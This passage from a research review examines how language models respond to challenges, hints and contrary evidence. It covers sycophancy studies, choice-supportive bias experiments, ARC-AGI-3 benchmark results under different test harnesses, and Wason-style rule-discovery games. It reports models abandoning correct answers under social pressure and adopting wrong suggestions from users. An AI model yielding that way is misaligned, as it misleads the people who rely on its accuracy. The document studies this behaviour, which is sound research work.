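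The experimenters challenged six models from 2024 with eight messages: "Are you sure?", simple disagreement, a wrong suggestion, hurt feelings, rudeness, a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagree, and a pretence of agreement that substituted a wrong option. GPT-4o scored highest on consistency (1.69) and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowest (1.25). Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most correct first answers, 85% against GPT-4o's 78%, but came fourth on consistency with 1.51. A model's initial accuracy was evidently a poor predictor of its consistency. GPT-4o was also less accurate under challenge when the instructions set up a friendly exchange, averaging 64% compared with 71% without them.

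### Reasoning models under pressure

A model that has worked out its answer step by step might be expected to defend it better. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested this by sending the same eight messages, in random order, to nine reasoning models. They started with 700 questions and continued with those that each model answered correctly. Results for six of the models show how widely they differed:

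| Model | First answer correct | Correct answers abandoned at least once | Later rounds correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 13% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 16% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 52% | 86.3% |

Eight of the nine models had significantly better position-weighted scores than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which gave and abandoned the most correct answers. In half of the cases where it abandoned a correct answer, it gave wrong answers for at least two rounds and then returned to the right one. The paper suggests that some models used the extra rounds to recover from errors, because their later accuracy exceeded their first-answer accuracy. But the later figure covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so there were no initial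 errors to recover from.

Suggesting a wrong answer ("I think the answer should be…") was the most consistently effective form of pressure, ranking first or second on every model. Claiming expertise was the least effective on most models. Claude 4.5 was especially vulnerable to the claim that most people disagreed, while the GPT models gave way more often to hurt feelings and rudeness. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute half of all failures to self-doubt and social conformity. But five of the eight messages fall into those two categories by definition, so the figure is little evidence of why models yield.

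Confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The experimenters also report an average confidence of 96% and conclude that long reasoning makes models overconfident. Their formula inflates that figure because it averages over a fixed phrase, "The correct answer:", as well as the answer itself. If the model is certain to write the phrase, an answer it gives a 50% probability scores 87%. Models did abandon correct answers more often when they were less confident, giving up 8.8% of those in the least confident third, roughly twice the rate in the most confident third.

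Smaller open models show a stronger version of this pattern. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" They also abandoned between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly, depending on the model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only questions that a model still answered correctly after the options were reordered. On these questions, objections without content flipped 10.7% of Mistral 7B's answers and 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

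Models also yield in longer and more natural conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user who adapts to their replies. In one scenario, a team lead insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should hold its position if the user only insists, but change it if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits to this. Under sustained pressure the models tended to yield, and an instruction to put accuracy first made them colder towards the user. The test probably overstates how often models yield in ordinary use, because its designers built each scenario twice and preferred versions on which another model had failed. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models sometimes moved further towards the user's view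 over several rounds.

### Holding a right answer and accepting a better one

Most of these tests measure only whether a model keeps a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures whether a model accepts a correct suggestion, and tests 17 models on both abilities. Its "stick-or-switch" design turns a multiple-choice medical question into a series of smaller choices.

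To test holding, the experimenters first offer the correct answer and one wrong option. Each later round introduces another wrong option, and the model can keep its answer or switch. It succeeds only if it still has the correct answer when the options run out. To test acceptance, they remove the correct answer and offer one wrong option alongside "None of the above". If the model correctly chooses "None of the above", the next round introduces either the correct answer or another wrong one. This shows whether the model can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, though it doesn't quite test recovery from a wrong hypothesis, since the model hasn't adopted a wrong answer. The results below are for MedQA, which uses questions from the American medical licensing exam.

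| Model | Correct, all options at once | Held the correct answer | Accepted a correct suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6% | 42.6% | 79.5% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 65.7% | 36.3% |

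Across the 17 models, those that hold on to more of their correct answers also tend to accept more correct suggestions (a correlation of about 0.8), so the models don't divide neatly into stubborn and pliable ones. Models that know more medicine tend to do better on both measures. Models also yield more often as the questions get harder. On difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions and GPT-4o accepted 53.0%.

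Guo and colleagues emphasise what they call blind switching, in which a model accepts good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate. Only five of the 17 models clearly fit that description, namely the three larger Qwen 3 models and two models with a billion parameters each. The Qwen results look more like arbitrary choice than deference to a user, and a fault in the test's format could produce them. On another medical set, with four options per question, these three models kept the correct answer through all three rounds 13.2–13.5% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected if a coin toss decided each round. The other models usually distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, though many did so poorly.

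Whether the user names an answer also matters. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared objections with and without a suggested answer, using small open models and short factual questions. An objection alone made correct answers unstable but almost never corrected wrong ones. Suggesting an answer swayed the models whether it was right or wrong, and when two of the model families adopted a correct answer, they usually copied it word for word. Tran then tested 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and a fresh conversation corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. The model probably kept these wrong answers because it didn't know the correct ones.

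### Two biases in one model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. The researchers asked the model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak in Thailand. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, using a separate set of questions to adjust them to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

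A second prompt repeated the question and let the model change its answer. The prompt included the model's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Because the model had no memory beyond the transcript, the experimenters could hide its first answer from it and still know how confident it had been. The prompt also described advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

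Showing Gemma its own answer made it much less likely to switch. Across all kinds of advice, it switched in 32.5% of cases when its answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never switched when its answer was visible and it received no advice. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* found signs of a similar bias in experiments across 19 models.

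Further experiments narrowed down the cause. On an easy task (which of two numbers is even?), Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when the experimenters had inserted a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when it was Gemma's own correct answer, so Gemma doesn't seem to be simply copying what it sees. The bias also persisted when the prompt supplied the latitudes of imaginary cities, so it doesn't depend on a conflict between the prompt and facts learned in training. It disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then switched in 31.3% of cases with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible.

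Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. If it is 80% confident in one latitude and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other, Bayes' rule turns odds of 4 to 1 into 12 to 7, or about 63%. An ideal reasoner would therefore become less confident but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule required. In this example, a fall that large would leave it about 37% confident, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have, so Kumaran and colleagues distinguish the effect from ordinary sycophancy, which they would expect to exaggerate agreement as well.

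The clearest example is Gemma's response to uninformative advice. When a question has two options, advice that is right 50% of the time has a Bayes factor of one, so it should not change the model's confidence. Yet when its own answer was hidden, Gemma switched answers more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%. When the adviser was 70% accurate, the threshold was 96%.

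When the model's answer is visible and the adviser disagrees, the two biases have opposite effects. The table shows how often each model switched after opposing advice, and how far its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian ideal. It has no confidence figures for o1-preview because OpenAI did not give access to the probabilities.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
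|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

The larger Gemma model ends up almost exactly right on average because its errors cancel. The smaller one still favors its own answer slightly too much, while GPT-4o overreacts to disagreement even when its answer is visible. A test that used only opposing advice would make GPT-4o look pliable and hide its bias toward keeping visible answers. When nobody disagreed, it changed only 0.7% of its visible answers but 35.2% of its hidden ones. In the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues present the two biases as competing mechanisms that operate across diverse models.

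### How far this reconciles the two views

The account fits the difference between how models respond to users who object and users who don't. In the experiments on instructions revealed in pieces, the user added details but never disputed an answer, so little counteracted the model's tendency to keep its earlier answers. "Are you sure?" sounds like disagreement and triggers the overreaction. The same model could therefore build on a bad guess for several rounds and then abandon a good answer as soon as someone questioned it.

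Some results fit this account less easily. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trained models followed the user's suggestion on 12–52% of the questions they knew when "I think the answer is X" was part of the original question, and on 61–100% when the same sentence came after they had answered. A bias towards their own answers should have made the later suggestion less persuasive. The most likely explanation within this account is that the sentence contradicts the model only once it has answered, and that the weight these models gave to contradiction outweighed their bias towards their own answers.

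The failures in *Feedback Friction* are harder to explain on this view. Repeated disagreement should have made the solvers abandon their answers, but some kept returning to rejected options. Tran's results suggest a reason. When a model chooses between two latitudes, an adviser who disagrees also reveals which answer to adopt, whereas the feedback to the solvers concealed the correct answer. An objection alone can make a model less sure of its answer without indicating a better one. This would explain why models readily accept a wrong suggestion yet fail to recover from a mistake, but the explanation rests on comparing experiments that used different models and tasks.

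The account also comes from multiple-choice questions with only two rounds. It doesn't explain why a program would keep a function from an interpretation the model has abandoned, since the model has changed only part of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with another model's answer suggests a way to test the account in longer tasks. If a model does worse in long conversations because it favors its own answers, attributing its earlier attempts to someone else should reduce the losses, even if nothing else in the transcript changes. If the losses remain, the length and clutter of the transcript become more likely causes.

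## The view that the test set-up makes models look stuck

A model can also look stuck because of the harness, the software and rules used to test it. If the harness deletes the model's reasoning between rounds, or ends the run before the model has had time to recover, a low score is weak evidence about whether the model can change its mind. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games without instructions. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on it, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Part of that rise came from better models, and the rest came from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning.

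### Learning a game by playing it

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The picture changes only when the player acts. A language model receives each picture as text, along with the number of the current level. A round is one action and the picture or short animation that follows it.

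The player has to guess the rules and the goal, and replace wrong guesses. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. According to the benchmark's technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that players could not rely on cultural knowledge. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games and keeps 110 hidden. It uses half of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

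The score depends on speed as well as success. For each completed level,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ the model's actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, or the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model that needs fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, with zero for any level the model doesn't complete.

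In a game with five levels and a baseline of 20 actions on each, a model might complete the first two levels in 20 actions each and the third in 40, then fail the fourth. Its score would be (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%. On the third level, it may have spent 20 actions on a wrong theory, dropped it, and then played as well as a person. It would have recovered fully but earned only a quarter of the credit for the level. ARC Prize had a similar problem with human players when it originally used the second-best player as the baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a person's score.

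ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because long runs of the strongest models can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at five times the baseline earns only 4% anyway. The effect is small for that level, but a model stopped on level 2 never sees the later levels, and levels 3 to 5 make up 80% of the game's score in the five-level example. A model that would have found the right theory on its 110th action loses the chance to use it on those levels. The limit could therefore greatly lower the scores of models that recover late, though it has little effect on models that never recover. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run, although its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

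### A lucky win and a wrong theory

In May 2026 the scores were still close to zero, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

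The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions. It wrongly theorized that a click teleported the active character, but the level was forgiving enough that its moves worked anyway. The wrong theory could produce this win as easily as the right one, so the win had a Bayes factor close to one and should have barely changed Opus's confidence in the theory. Instead, Opus carried the theory into the second level, where the player has to match shapes and push objects. It settled on a simpler rule, "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

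GPT-5.5 failed the same game in a different way. It correctly worked out that there were two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but it never settled on this account or built a plan on it. In ar25, a game about reflections, it noticed the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concludes that Opus committed too readily to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 struggled to commit to any. An instruction to doubt its first theory might have helped Opus on ka59, but it would not have helped GPT-5.5, which already had too many theories.

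Only Opus's behaviour on ka59 is persistence in the strict sense. In ar25, Opus understood the mirrored movement by its fourth action and completed the first level. At step 227, during the second level, it discovered that the axis of the mirror could move. It then began inventing rules about punching holes and flipping shapes, and so lost a correct hypothesis that nobody had challenged. The most common failure in the replays appeared in cd82. Opus learned within six steps that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it. We can't tell from a score near zero whether a model refused to give up a theory or never formed a useful one.

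The analysis gives examples of each failure but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how much of the low score came from persistence. The contrast between the two models is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted the model to describe its interpretation of the game. A model that has to keep explaining what it sees may well mention more possibilities than one that is just playing.

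### What the harness threw away

Two months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for the low scores. It attributed much of the confusion of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the harness. The model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the official test.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a reasoning model, and the official harness discarded its private thinking after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and inferences that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. ARC Prize did tell models that their entire reply would carry over to the next round, but a model could keep a theory only by writing it into that reply.

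The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 pictures fit within that limit, and the model's own words leave room for fewer. Opus 4.7 had needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59. If the same limit applied to its run, the harness began dropping the pictures behind its teleporting theory early in the second level, while the theory could remain in its newer notes. The model would then have had the theory without the evidence it needed to check it.

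OpenAI turned on two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation, so the model can read it before its next move. *Compaction* replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, whereas the official harness cut that part off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. The new score is not far below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored, based on the published game logs.

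OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, and it has an obvious interest in showing its model and programming interface at their best. Its explanation is still plausible, because neither setting gives the model any hint about the games. But compaction could make a wrong theory about a game harder to drop, because a summary can present an open question as settled, as Lin and colleagues found.

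The finding also affects how to interpret the May replays. A model that has to rebuild its understanding before every move will keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. Opus may have had an advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, part of the difference between a model that commits and one that wavers could come from what each could remember.

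Scores also rose that summer for reasons other than better memory. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on the official test, which ARC Prize credited to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18% a few months before.

### The newer model and the fuller harness

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, much as in OpenAI's experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games for six settings of how much the model reasons:

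| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two columns, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, the provider's harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. In the left-hand column, where the harness discarded the model's thinking, the score depended heavily on how much the model thought before each move. In the right-hand column, where the harness kept the thinking, the model did almost as well at the lowest settings as at the highest, and the small differences mean little because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

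Results for the previous model make it possible to estimate the two gains separately.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the newer model scored about 55 points higher than the older one on the semi-private games. In the fuller harness it scored about 60 points higher, although that comparison mixes public and semi-private games. Switching to the fuller harness added 25 points for the older model and 36 for the newer one, so the change of model mattered more than the change of harness. This estimate assumes that the standard harness changed little between July and September. Scores are also capped at 100%, so the provider's harness might have helped Astra more than could be measured.

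Some of Astra's gain in the standard harness may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. One note listed the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. Other models had taken similar but less precise notes. A model that writes such notes loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning, so even the scores in the standard harness partly measure how well a model copes with that deletion.

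In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Every test of a theory uses an action, so Astra must have either avoided most wrong theories or dropped them within a few moves.

### Why ARC Prize keeps the plain harness

ARC Prize still reports scores in the standard harness, now alongside scores in the model provider's harness. It keeps the standard one because it wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also worries that if designers put enough strategy into a harness, the score will measure the designers' skill instead of the model's.

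The technical report illustrates this worry with Claude Opus 4.6. In a harness built by outside researchers, the model's score on a variant of the game tr87 rose from 0% to 97.1%, while its score on bp35 stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the researchers had designed theirs around three other games, so the example shows that the benefit carried over to some new games but not to others.

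The worry about built-in strategy hardly applies to retained reasoning, which contains only the model's own thoughts. A human tester had no notepad but did remember what they had just been thinking. The provider's harness is therefore the fairer test of whether a model abandons a wrong hypothesis. The plain harness also tests whether the model knows what to write down before the rest disappears. That ability matters in practice, since many programs that use language models also trim or discard old material.

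The worry is more serious for harnesses that organise the model's thinking. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write its theory of each game as a program. Verification software checked that the program reproduced everything the model had seen so far. When the model used another tool to carry out a plan, the tool compared each predicted picture with the real one and stopped at the first difference. In this harness GPT-5.5, the model that could not settle on a theory in May, completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%.

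This is far from 0.43%, but several things changed at once. The model could write and run code, it played public games, and it had up to 1,500 actions per level. The harness also did part of what the test is meant to measure, because a program that halts with an error message is much harder for a model to overlook than a picture that contradicts its theory.

In a follow-up experiment, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of the agent to find out which parts of the design were responsible. One kept its theory as text, one had to write it as a program, one also received regular prompts to simplify the program, and one added checks against past observations. The version with checks scored highest at every setting with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly. Using a better model or more reasoning often raised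 scores more than changing the version did. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version that kept its theory as text completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so they may have been in its training data. If they weren't, then a capable model with files and a place to run code needed no special mechanism to make it address its mistakes.

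NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from a baseline of 30% to 100% on the public games when the model ran in NVIDIA's own agent system. Results on public games deserve some caution because anyone designing a harness can study the games. ARC Prize has also changed its account of how hard the public games are. Its technical report says they are easier than the hidden ones, while its current policy says they are harder than the semi-private set.

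### Wrong beliefs in winning runs

High scores suggest that models correct their mistakes, but they don't show it directly. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the corrections themselves. They asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 completed games from 64 players with published records of language models playing the same games. For each player, they looked for wrong conclusions about the rules and for later evidence that the player had replaced them. They counted only conclusions the player had accepted, not passing guesses.

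| | Completed games | Wrong conclusions | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 144 | 15 | 11 (73%) |
| Models in special harnesses | 119 | 593 | 451 (76%) |

The two rates are close, but the human rate is based on 15 cases, so one case could change it by about seven points. The models' records contained about five wrong conclusions per game, compared with one in every ten games for people. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference partly reflects how each group expresses itself, because models write out their theories as explicit statements that a reader can check, while people say much less. People also said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, without offering any explanation, while the models did so 29 times.

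Even in games that the models won, 142 wrong conclusions have no recorded correction. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 while believing something false about the game. A model can evidently complete a whole game this way, so a win is weak evidence that the model understood the rules.

The bigger problem is that these counts come only from completed games. Suppose a model reaches one wrong conclusion in each of 100 games and corrects it in 50 of them. It wins those 50 games, plus 25 of the others despite the mistake. It corrected the mistake in 67% of its 75 wins, although its true correction rate is 50%. The count leaves out runs that failed because of a wrong theory, which matter most for the question of persistence. The human figures have the same bias, since the researchers kept only the games that people finished.

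The paper has little on failed runs that could correct for this. The three harnesses behind the 119 wins also produced six failures, five of them from one harness. Liu and colleagues say these six can't give a general failure rate, and the published counts of corrections exclude them. They also selected the records from one harness, VISTA, for success. The 100 runs without a special harness include many more failures. For example, in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra completed only 12 of the 25 public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort completed none.

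The paper does report a different error for some of these runs, in which a model recognises a rule correctly and later drifts away from it. GPT-6 Astra did this with 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised (25%) in the standard harness, and with 4 of 132 (3%) in the provider's harness. The provider's harness keeps the model's private reasoning but leaves less of it in the public record, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The direction of the difference still fits OpenAI's account. When a harness deletes the model's thinking, the model loses correct hypotheses as well as the evidence against wrong ones, and someone who looks only at the score might mistake this forgetting for stubbornness.

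The same records let us compare models and harnesses on the public games, which have 183 levels. In the plain set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed 48 levels, Claude Opus 5 completed 95 and GPT-6 Astra completed 137. In Schema, a harness in which the model builds a working program of the game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 182. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol to Schema therefore helped more than replacing it with GPT-6 Astra in the plain set-up would have. When only retained reasoning and compaction changed, replacing the model helped more than changing the harness. How much of a score is due to the model depends on how much of the work the harness does.

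### Results up to December 2026

By the end of the year, the strongest models scored close to the maximum in their providers' harnesses, but their scores in the standard harness still varied widely. The standard harness scores below come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's competition results (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
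| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*. It most likely belongs in the right-hand column, because the other two models' figures in that column match their scores in the provider's harness. Fable 5.2 leads in the harness where models have to rely on their own notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the one where they can keep their reasoning.

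Smaller models can also do well with a suitable harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its theories with short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. It still has these files when the conversation grows too long and the model has to continue in a new one. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the list of rejected hypotheses contributed.

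ARC Prize itself warns against reading too much into these scores, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. An action in a given situation always has the same effect, so one clear contradiction refutes a theory about the rules. Outside such games, a failed attempt may result from chance or a faulty tool, so a model has to judge whether the failure means its hypothesis is wrong.

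## Whether models look for evidence against their own hypothesis

Contrary evidence can lead a model to drop a hypothesis only if the model encounters it. In the experiments on feedback and on doubting users, someone else raised the objection. In a guessing game or a laboratory, the model chooses what to test, and it may never choose a test that could show its hypothesis is wrong.

### Wason's game and a later correction

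Wason's *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960) reports the original version of the number game. Wason gave 29 young adults the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to write down a reason for each triple they tried. They announced a rule once they felt highly confident, and anyone who was wrong could keep testing until 45 minutes had passed. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people named it in their first announcement and 21 found it eventually, but nine announced at least two wrong rules.

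Wason could use the written reasons to compare each triple with the idea behind it. According to the summary by Jhaveri and colleagues, people who were right the first time tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their current idea for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong the first time.

Wason designed the game so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 is likely to guess even numbers that rise by two, but the rule is any three numbers in increasing order. The obvious guesses are all narrower than the rule, so every triple that fits one of them also fits the rule. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is a general preference for positive tests. The table shows when that preference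 does harm by comparing the same three triples in Wason's game and in a reversed version, where the guess is broader than the rule.

| Triple | Rule: increasing numbers. Guess: even numbers rising by two | Rule: even numbers rising by two. Guess: increasing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Positive test, yes: guess survives | Positive test, yes: guess survives |
| 1, 2, 3 | Negative test, yes: guess refuted | Positive test, no: guess refuted |
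| 6, 4, 2 | Negative test, no: guess survives | Negative test, no: guess survives |

The triple 1, 2, 3 refutes the guess both times, but it is a negative test in one case and a positive test in the other. Only a negative test can refute a guess that is too narrow, and only a positive test can refute one that is too broad. If the guess and the rule overlap, either kind can refute it. For example, if the rule is "increasing numbers" and the guess is "even numbers", then 6, 4, 2 fits the guess but gets a no, while 1, 3, 5 breaks the guess but gets a yes. Players can't know which situation they are in, so it makes sense to try both kinds of test. Even the last row of the table has some value, since the no to 6, 4, 2 rules out "any even numbers", which a player might otherwise have tried next.

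*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* adds that a player can solve Wason's game without trying to refute anything. Someone who wonders what happens with odd numbers may try 1, 3, 5 and refute their guess by accident. A count of negative tests therefore doesn't necessarily show why the player chose them.

### Eight models and sixteen rules

In 2024, language models played this kind of game badly. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 50 hidden rules, allowing up to 30 tests and one final guess for each. The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14. Many models kept trying to confirm the first plausible rule they thought of. OpenAI's o1-preview rarely repeated a test, but it stopped after about eight tests per rule and found 12 rules. Banatt and colleagues concluded that it did worse than Claude because it gathered too little evidence.

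Jhaveri and colleagues tested their models on 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd", "mixed signs" and "all cube numbers". Each rule came with five starting triples, so each model played 80 games. Every starting triple fit four of the rules, so it wasn't enough to identify the right one. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fit. It never learned whether the guess was right, and the game continued even after a correct guess. A game counted as a success if the model guessed the right rule in any round, even if it later dropped that guess.

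To classify the tests, another model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fit the guess. The last column below gives the ratio of incompatible (negative) to compatible (positive) tests, so 0.5 means one negative test for every two positive ones.

| Model | Success | First guess right | Average rounds to success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With thinking* | | | | |
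| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 9% | 11.1 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 11% | 11.8 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 15% | 10.8 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 8% | 8.1 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 13% | 7.4 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 9% | 10.9 | 0.15 |
| *Without thinking* | | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 23% | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 18% | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 5% | 9.4 | 0.37 |
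| GPT-4o | 11% | 11% | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 5.0 | 0.35 |

The paper's count of eleven models includes three Qwen3 models twice, once with written reasoning (thinking mode) and once without. All the models made more positive tests than negative ones. GPT-4o's nine successes were all first guesses, made before it had tested anything. In the other 71 games, it never found the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

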